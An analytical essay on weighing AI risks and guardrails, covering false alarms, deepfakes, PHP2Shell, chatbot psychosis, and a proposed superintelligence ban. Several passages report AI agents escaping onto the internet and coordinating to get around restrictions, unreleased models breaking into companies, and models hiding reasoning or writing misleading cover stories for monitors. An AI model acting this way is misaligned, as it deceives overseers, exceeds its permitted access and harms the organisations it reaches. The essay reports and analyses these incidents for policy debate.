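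This history is a good reason to be suspicious of any claim about chatbots that people once made about radio, especially if it treats all children as equally vulnerable, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Orben chose fears about children's leisure, many of which look quaint now, and a list that began with cigarettes and leaded petrol would suggest the opposite lesson. Chatbots also differ importantly from radio because they can reply to a suicidal child. Orben herself cites David Collingridge's warning that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, changing it has become slow and expensive.

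### Six tests

The tone of a debate and the accuracy of past fears are therefore poor guides to whether a precaution is proportionate. It is more useful to ask questions whose answers could count against either side.

| Test | Sign of alarmism | Sign of complacency |
|---|---|---|
| A known denominator | Counting cases without asking how many people used the system | Quoting a tiny rate and ignoring that it applies to a billion people |
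| A comparison without AI | Blaming AI for every harm in which it played a part | Assuming that the same harm would have happened anyway |
| Harm that rises with exposure | Predicting disaster long after use has soared and harm has not | Dismissing worse outcomes among heavy users without studying them |
| Predictions fixed in advance and scored | Moving the date whenever the harm fails to arrive | Never saying how much harm would be enough to justify action |
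| Concern that follows the evidence | Staying just as worried after the main evidence collapses | Staying just as calm after strong new evidence appears |
| A measure that targets the harm and can end | Restricting far more than the danger requires, with no review | Adopting a measure that leaves the harm untouched, or dropping a safeguard without checking the result |

The exposure test can mislead because distressed people may use chatbots more. It works best when something unrelated to people's health changes how much they use chatbots, such as a long outage or a randomised rollout.

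Others can score a prediction only if it includes a number and a date. For example, a person who thinks chatbots often cause psychosis might predict that first hospital admissions for psychosis will rise by at least 10% within two years in places where chatbot use doubles. A sceptic might predict a rise of less than 2%. A rise of 1% would count heavily against the first person, a rise of 12% would count against the sceptic, and a rise of 5% would count against both.

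Nobody can pass all six tests when a danger is new. Lacking a denominator is not a sign of alarmism if people admit it and try to find one. It becomes a problem when they demand a burdensome restriction as though they knew the rate. We can use the tests to judge a concern and the response to it, but not to prove that a danger is real, because an alarmist can be right by luck and a careful person can take a sensible precaution against something that turns out to be harmless.

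### When the feared harm does not happen

When people take a precaution and no harm follows, critics will call it a false alarm and supporters will say it worked. The lack of harm is almost no help in deciding who is right. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that if it is, their precaution has a 90% chance of preventing all harm. If no harm occurs, the probability that the danger was real falls only to 47%.

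A place that took no precaution is much more informative than one that did. If a real danger would have caused visible harm there 90% of the time and none appears, the probability that the danger is real falls from 50% to 9%. We can therefore distinguish a false alarm from a successful precaution by finding people who faced the same danger without the protection.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency, describe a case where an alarm can be shown to be false. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a US army base fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the deadly virus of 1918. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million Americans, a fifth of the population, received the vaccine. Officials suspended the programme after 107 reported cases of a rare neurological disease,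 including six deaths, because the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter. Vaccinating Americans can't explain why other countries escaped too, so the alarm was false.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew in early 1976. But the concern behind it didn't follow the evidence closely. When British researchers infected six volunteers, four had minor symptoms and two had none. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. Storing it could have lost time if the flu had spread quickly, but it would have spared people the side effects.

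### The record of regulatory false alarms

The swine flu programme is one of only four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner confirmed. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation and checked each one against reviews by scientific bodies. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and there was "high confidence" in later evidence that the risk did not exist.

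| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other two false alarms were the US government's reluctance to allow irradiated food and its 1971 decision to have farmers plant extra maize in case a plant disease devastated the crop again. Saccharin is on the list because the United States required warning labels in 1977 after the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind these cancers was probably irrelevant to humans.

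Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored, and that fear of false alarms is misplaced. One objection is that how they chose cases favours precaution. They don't count a disputed case as a false alarm, however weak the evidence of harm. They also exclude the scare over the MMR vaccine because no government restricted it, even though fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

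The rate of false alarms depends heavily on these choices. Four false alarms out of 88 cases is 5%. But only 32 of the cases ended with a clear verdict on whether the risk was real, and four out of 32 is 13%. If the 32 disputed cases were eventually settled and half proved to be regulated risks that did not exist, there would be 20 false alarms among 64 settled cases, or 31%.

The 88 cases are accusations that critics chose to publish, not a random sample of regulations, so none of these percentages measures the share of precautions that are unnecessary. The comparison with ignored dangers has a similar weakness, because it relies on a series of reports that set out to collect them. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

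Their study gives much better support to a narrower conclusion, that accusations of alarmism are often wrong. Critics dismissed acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as scares, but all three risks were real. Someone who calls a fear of AI a panic therefore needs evidence too.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

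OpenAI never said how much misuse it expected, so nobody can check its prediction. It also had no good estimate of how much fake news people would write without the model. But it became less concerned when evidence of misuse did not appear, and the restriction covered one model and ended within nine months. The main drawback was that outside researchers had to wait for the full version.

The quiet of 2019 probably wasn't a sign that the delay had worked. In August two recent graduates published their own replica of the full model, which gave people a way around the restriction, and after November everyone could use the original. If the delay had been holding back a flood of fake news, one should have followed these releases, but none became apparent. OpenAI could reply that the delay gave others time to build tools for detecting machine-written text, but those tools were too unreliable to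 have stopped a large campaign on their own.

The fear about GPT-2 was probably mistaken, but the response was close to proportionate because it was temporary and imposed little burden. Treating the episode as proof that later warnings are also false would be complacent, because GPT-2 often lost coherence after a few paragraphs, and its harmlessness is weak evidence about models that can break into computers.

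### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

An early case seemed to confirm warnings that deepfakes would sway the 2024 elections. That January, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

Later counts found much less AI deception in elections than people had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, such as when candidates used it to translate their speeches. The deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI, by hiring an impersonator or editing a video. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during major elections in 2024.

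These counts have gaps. Meta was measuring its own services, fact-checkers miss private messages, and the number of fakes does not show how many votes they changed. Still, a forecast that deepfakes would decide a major election can be tested, and there is no good evidence that it came true in 2024.

Precautions might explain part of the shortage of influential fakes. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused about 250,000 requests for images of leading US politicians in the month before the presidential election, though many of these requests were probably jokes. But anyone could download an open-weight image model with no such filter and make the same pictures. If filters had been all that prevented a wave of deceptive fakes, the wave should have come from those models instead. Influential fakes were scarce from every source, which suggests that the main fear was exaggerated.

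Some people were still harmed, including the New Hampshire voters. A rule against using cloned voices to tell people not to vote would target that harm directly. The 2024 evidence does not support a ban on all AI images of candidates, which would also block satire and translated speeches.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, a security team working with AI built working attacks. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of maintainers had known about the problem all that time. They had good reason in 2024 to think the bugs were harmless, but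 that judgement depended on what attackers could do, and AI later enabled them to do more.

Researchers gave the name PHP2Shell to a pair of software flaws. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes how the maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October and organisations around the world rushed to install them. In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, Pavur (2026) recalls news articles claiming that any attacker could take over any of millions of PHP services with a few web requests.

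Some organisations did more than install the fixes. According to *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026), the British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution. Banks in Japan went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

The first evidence was reassuring. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were still no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

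Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network connected to the US government. The reported breach is serious, but it was a targeted operation, not the collapse of the web. In Ferreira's headline, the attack "ravages servers", which goes well beyond these reports, while Whittaker writes that site owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

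The decoy servers are the most useful evidence on whether this was a false alarm, because they lacked the fix. Attacks on them succeeded, so the danger was real, and some of the patched servers would probably have been at risk without the fix. But a researcher had set up the decoys to be attacked, so they can't show how often ordinary unpatched servers would have been broken into. To find that out, investigators would have to compare websites that installed the fixes on the first day with similar ones that installed them a week later. If the late ones had many more break-ins, patching quickly prevented a lot of harm.

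Installing the fixes and shutting down services are separate precautions. The fixes removed the flaws and caused most site owners little trouble, so they were easy to justify without knowing the attack rate. Going offline stopped people from using public services and bank accounts. It made sense where an organisation held sensitive records and needed several hours to install the fix, but much less sense for a page of public information. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted. It may have done so by shutting down some services, but not by installing the fixes.

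### Psychosis linked to chatbots

Psychosis linked to chatbots has happened, unlike an election decided by deepfakes. It is still unclear how often chatbots cause or worsen it, and the tests give mixed results. The Vanderbilt study supplied a rough denominator, but nobody has adequately compared chatbot users with similar people who didn't use chatbots, or separated the effect of sycophantic models from that of growing use.

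The Harvard psychiatrist John Torous followed the evidence, becoming less worried when the wave of patients he had expected did not arrive. Someone who still called the problem an epidemic after seeing the hospital records would be ignoring the evidence. But dismissing every case because the patient was already ill would be complacent, since a chatbot can make an existing illness worse.

Safeguards might also explain why the feared wave of cases never came. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to delusions in October 2025, and the Vanderbilt records continue until April 2026. Researchers could calculate the monthly rate of new cases per chatbot user. If the rate fell after October among ChatGPT users but not among users of chatbots without a similar update, the safeguard would be a likely cause. If the rate had been equally low in both groups all along, the original fear was probably too great.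 Because few cases are known, several hospitals would have to combine their records.

This uncertainty doesn't have to delay every response. Unlike a general ban on chatbots, training a chatbot not to endorse delusions passes the last test, because the training targets the harm and the company can revise it if it makes the chatbot worse at discussing religion or fiction.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

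People sometimes argue that because AI has improved faster than expected, its dangers must be greater than expected too. There is good evidence for the premise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

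| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters' estimate of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
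| Most forecasters' view of large effects on economic output and employment | None by now | None by October 2026 |

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was nearly exact on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. That error matters for near-term harm because criminals can use AI's hacking ability.

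The harm AI causes depends on more than its skill. Someone has to want to misuse it, get access to it and overcome the victim's defences, and defenders may have the same skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster expects AI to raise the number of attempted computer break-ins from 100 to 200, with 10% succeeding, which gives 20 break-ins. AI turns out to be more capable than expected, and attackers make 400 attempts. If defenders use it to repair their systems and only 4% succeed, there will be 16 break-ins, which is fewer than forecast. If 8% succeed, there will be 32. A forecaster can therefore underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating the harm.

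For some harms, the link between capability and risk is even weaker. The risk that a chatbot will encourage a delusion depends heavily on how readily it agrees with people, and a company can make a model better at mathematics and less sycophantic at the same time. Image generators also improved rapidly before 2024, but the election deepfakes that people feared had little visible effect.

The tendency to underestimate AI capabilities is a reason to trust old safety findings less. A flaw that a weak model failed to turn into an attack during a safety test, or a bug that nobody could exploit, may be dangerous a year later. Developers and regulators should therefore repeat such tests with each new generation of models instead of relying on earlier results.

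The last row of Todd's table can mislead people in the other direction. Forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on output and employment by late 2026, but those figures are a poor measure of most of the harms that guardrails address. If chatbots caused 1,000 suicides a year, or people used image generators to humiliate a million children, national output would hardly change.

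## Measures that near-term harms cannot justify alone

Fraud, sexual deepfakes and hacking by AI agents justify many guardrails, but some of the best-known proposals in AI policy would do little to reduce these harms. For example, a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would not remove sexual deepfakes from the internet, so its supporters need to justify it with more than the harm AI has already done.

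The table sorts eight measures by the weakest premise that can justify each. The measures in the first four rows may also help against worse dangers, but people can support these measures without believing in those dangers.

| Measure | Weakest sufficient premise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis response in chatbots | Documented harm | Some users are in danger, and a helpline message costs little |
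| Filters on sexual images | Documented harm | Victims can point to the fakes |
| Permissions for AI agents | Documented harm | Agents have broken into real companies |
| Incident reporting | Documented harm | Victims, police and insurers need the counts |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | Severe misuse | The evidence comes mostly from tests, not attacks |
| Protecting model weights from foreign spies | Severe misuse | Ordinary criminals can already use open-weight models |
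| A long pause in advanced development | Catastrophic risk | It would hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones |
| A ban on superintelligence | Catastrophic risk | No such system has harmed anyone yet |

It is debatable whether securing model weights belongs in this category. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. Developers already have a commercial reason to keep out ordinary thieves, but stopping a foreign intelligence service costs much more. Documented harms give little reason to pay for that level of security, because a fraudster can download a capable open-weight model for free. Theft adds serious danger mainly when the stolen model can do something that open models can't, such as run a major cyberattack.

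If tests showed that one model gave novices real help with a weapon, the risk of severe misuse would justify holding that model back until the developer fixed it. A long pause on all advanced models would need a much larger danger to justify it, because it would also delay the medicines and software that harmless models might produce.

### Biological weapons and other severe misuse

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people and that nobody could have carried out without AI. That averages ten deaths a year, a loss of $100 million if each life is valued at $10 million. If testing models and fixing those that fail prevented a quarter of such attacks, the benefit would be $25 million a year. Testing that cost $20 million a year would therefore be justified, as long as the annual chance of an attack was above 1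 in 1,250.

A filter that blocks most questions about biology is harder to justify because it also obstructs patients and drug developers. If it were as effective as the tests but cost $500 million a year, the yearly chance of an attack would have to be at least 2% to justify it. For an attack that killed a million people, a chance of 1 in 5,000 would be enough. The risk of severe misuse can therefore justify even expensive guardrails, but only with some evidence of how likely and how deadly an attack would be.

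The evidence that present-day AI increases the risk of bioweapons is incomplete. The office of Senator Bernie Sanders warns that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, and that bioweapons made with AI might kill tens of millions. But if specialists made those viruses in a laboratory, this shows little about what a novice could do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, recommends asking whether a new AI capability meaningfully changes the existing risk, for example by weakening current biosecurity safeguards. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screen every order, a model that explains how to design a pathogen adds less danger than it would without screening.

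### Adding catastrophe to the calculation

The cost-benefit inequality counts only near-term harm. To include catastrophe, add a term to its left-hand side:

N × h × a × e × V + p × L × r > C

Here p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe without the measure, L is the loss in dollars, and r is the fraction of that probability that the measure removes. For a catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States, L would be about $5,000 trillion, which is 340 million people multiplied by the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life. This figure leaves out people in other countries and future generations.

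The costs and near-term benefits in the next table are invented. The last column shows how much a measure would have to reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe (p × r) to make up for any amount by which its costs exceed its near-term benefits.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Near-term benefit | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating agents during tests | $5 million | $30 million | None |
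| Independent tests before release | $300 million | $250 million | 1 in 100 million |
| A pause in advanced development | $200 billion | $5 billion | 39 in a million |

Isolating agents is justified whether the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is zero or 10%, so arguing about that chance would waste time.

Whether a pause passes the cost-benefit test depends on the risk of catastrophe. If the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, a pause that removes 4% of it passes. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, removing all of it would be worth only $50 billion, so even a fully effective pause fails. People who agree about near-term harms such as deepfakes and break-ins can therefore still disagree about a pause.

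The pause also has to reduce the danger, not just postpone it. If developers spent the time learning how to control their systems, r could be large, but most of the risk would remain if they waited a year and then built the same systems in the same way.

### Paying to prevent catastrophe

Some arguments for preventing catastrophe rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that one prominent argument of this kind implies that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk. They conclude that a democratic government can't use it to set policy, and doesn't need to, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

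By the figures above, a one-in-a-million reduction in the yearly chance that everyone in the United States dies would be worth $5 billion, even with no value placed on future generations. A voter can therefore support some spending to prevent catastrophe without accepting an unusual moral theory. But a voter who puts the probability at exactly zero has no reason to spend anything, because the expected loss is also zero.

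The same arithmetic can justify almost anything. A $4 billion restriction passes if its supporters claim that it reduces the risk by one in a million, a change too small for anyone to measure. Opponents could claim that it raises the risk by the same amount because research would move to countries with weaker safeguards. Without evidence for either claim, the catastrophe term doesn't favour either side. Supporters of a burdensome measure should therefore have to show both how terrible the danger is and how the measure would reduce it.

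Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments could prepare for unlikely AI disasters without adopting every possible restriction. Governments could plan for very advanced AI in the way that defence planners prepare for an attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they think another is unlikely. They would also set triggers for reconsidering those plans. The suggested triggers include AI completing multi-week software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. Planning costs far less than pausing AI development, and the triggers would let sceptics check whether the case for stronger action has improved.

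### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines measures from all three groups. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the bill would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The bill has not become law.

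The sponsors' reasons, like the bill, combine near-term harms with catastrophic risks. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites break-ins by AI agents, possible bioweapons and the future of humanity. It also describes more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI that found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. That delay is a strong argument for better monitoring, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to building a system that could overthrow humanity.

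The parts of the proposal therefore need separate justifications.

| Part of the proposal | Weakest sufficient premise |
|---|---|
| Monitoring advanced systems for dangerous abilities | Documented harm |
| Removing an agent's ability to resist shutdown or attack computers without permission | Documented harm |
| Federal approval before deployment | Severe misuse |
| A pause on all systems above the training threshold | Catastrophic risk |
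| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Catastrophic risk |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from before the bill's introduction, gives the new agency the jobs in the first two rows. Neither requires a forecast. An AI agent that ignores a stop command can keep deleting a company's records, and the break-ins of 2026 are reason enough to look for such behaviour. Removing an AI's ability to attack computers without also removing its ability to defend them is harder than the summary suggests.

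Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that every advanced system would need federal approval before deployment. Near-term harms support this requirement poorly because they don't depend much on a model's size. A small model can run a harmful companion app or digitally undress someone in a photograph, and the training threshold would exempt it. A threshold makes more sense for addressing biological weapons and major cyberattacks if only the most capable models add much danger. Even then, the risk of severe misuse supports requiring approval only if officials publish their criteria and companies can appeal.

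The pause has the same problem with its threshold, and it has no end date, so it could last for years if Congress were slow to fund the department. The penalties also depend on the strongest premise. The sponsors propose up to 20 years in prison and compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence could kill millions of people, but 20 years would be far too harsh for developing a chatbot that gives bad advice.

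Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This objection isn't decisive, since governments also control explosives before anyone sets them off. The bill's breadth is a more serious problem. It would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that current models can automate such research, so by their own description the ban would cover AI that people already use.

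A ban that covers current models is much harder to justify than a ban on systems that don't exist yet, because it would immediately take useful tools from programmers, scientists and many others. A ban on future systems takes nothing away from current users, although it may deprive people of large benefits later. Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement. It would reduce the burden, but justifying it would still require assuming a risk of catastrophe, because faster AI research does not in itself injure anyone.

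Other proposals could be divided in the same way. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before companies use or deploy certain systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The risk of severe misuse could justify the tests even if legislators rejected the ban. A bill that treats the two as inseparable may lose the votes of legislators who would support the tests alone.

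### Failures that give no small warnings

Guardrails justified only by near-term harm may protect people too little. Regulators learned about weak isolation because agents broke into a few companies and did limited damage. A pathogen designed with AI, however, might cause no minor outbreaks before the one that kills a million people. An official who estimated the danger from past cases would put it at zero before the attack.

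The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and even if the yearly risk had been 50% throughout, there would have been about a 6% chance of no catastrophe by now. We can't tell from four years without a catastrophe whether the yearly risk is one in a million or 5%.

How much warning people get also depends on how fast AI improves. Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute about the likely pace. If progress is gradual, weaker systems will cause visible effects before stronger ones arrive, so governments can watch and adjust. If AI automates AI research, years of progress could take months or weeks, and much of it could happen inside a company before it releases anything, so outsiders would see little until it was too late to respond.

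Supporters of resilience reply that people can prepare for a disaster without predicting how it will start. Screening DNA orders makes a biological attack harder even if no smaller attack has come first. Hospitals with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a criminal, a government or a runaway AI agent caused it. Because such defences also work against other dangers, their near-term benefits may justify much of their cost.

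Resilience is a good answer to disasters from which society can recover. It is a much weaker answer to extinction or a permanent loss of human control, because nobody would be left who could recover. Resilience also takes time to build, and a hospital that plans to replace its computers over five years may not have that long. People who take these possibilities seriously have to argue openly that catastrophe should count in the decision, since near-term harms can't establish that.

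The break-ins of 2026 count somewhat against the idea that loss of control would come without warning, because they were small warnings. But a more capable system might hide its failures better, so people may not notice later failures even though they noticed these.

### Could safeguards make the eventual failure worse?

Small failures might be useful if they stopped people from building something more dangerous. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne develop this thought into an argument against safety measures, which they present as a puzzle. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

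Their argument about AI has the same structure. They assume that a failure, defined as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, will certainly happen. They also assume that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful, which makes that failure worse. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, then on these assumptions they shouldn't adopt safety measures.

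The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a safeguard an early failure will kill 20,000 people. The safeguard has a 90% chance of preventing failure altogether, but any failure that still happens will come later and kill 100,000. The safeguard then reduces expected deaths from 20,000 to 10,000. If it had only a 50% chance of preventing failure, expected deaths would rise to 50,000. In this example, the safeguard reduces expected deaths only if its chance of success is above 80%.

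The argument identifies a real danger: a safeguard could make people confident enough to build more powerful systems without being good enough to control them. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can be good enough, because they depend on fallible people and devices and get harder to improve as they approach perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same pace, a temporary lapse would eventually let something through. These are good reasons to doubt that any safeguard will work forever, but they don't show that failure is certain.

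The argument also covers only the first failure, but the total harm is what matters. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If nobody can save the town or the city, saving the village makes the first successful attack larger but still saves 2,000 lives. They accept this, but reply that a disaster in the village might lead the town to protect itself.

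The argument for withholding a safeguard depends largely on whether an early failure would make people stop developing AI. A climber with a broken ankle has to stop climbing, but AI companies can continue after an accident. They kept developing more powerful models after the break-ins of 2026, although those incidents were far smaller than the failures in the argument. If companies would continue after an early disaster, withholding the safeguard adds that disaster without preventing the later one.

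The argument doesn't apply to most near-term guardrails. A filter that blocks sexual deepfakes doesn't postpone a catastrophe, and Cappelen and colleagues say they don't object to ordinary measures to limit harm unless these speed up the development of more powerful AI. Safer products might speed it up by attracting investment. But nobody has shown that a helpline message has this effect, and leaving suicidal users without help to discourage investors would sacrifice people in real danger for a speculative benefit. Someone who gives no weight to catastrophe has even less reason to accept the argument, because it assumes that AI threatens humanity's existence.

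This concern applies more directly to methods for controlling the most advanced models. If a company is holding back a model because it can't control it, a partly effective method could persuade executives to release it.

### Warnings from employees

Anthropic and OpenAI may already face that choice. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Insiders disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, and some thought the companies should stop training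 new models.

This is testimony from anonymous sources, and the article contains no test results that an outsider could check. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter, so two dozen sources from companies with thousands of staff can't show how common the worry is. But these people can see systems that outsiders can't, and some senior staff have said similar things publicly. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

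Testimony like this should change the estimated probability of danger, but it can't settle the question. Suppose officials thought there was a 5% chance that the companies couldn't control their strongest models. If such testimony were five times as likely when that was true as when it was false, they should raise their estimate to about 21%. Nobody knows the real ratio, but an increase of that size would easily justify sending independent evaluators to test the models, which would replace testimony with evidence that others could examine. The same increase would be a weak basis for a long pause, because a model can be hard to control without being able to cause a catastrophe.

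In response to the report, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Documented harm supports Anthropic's point about internal models, since Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover such incidents. Requiring developers to isolate and monitor their internal models would address them, and legislators could defend that requirement to someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist.
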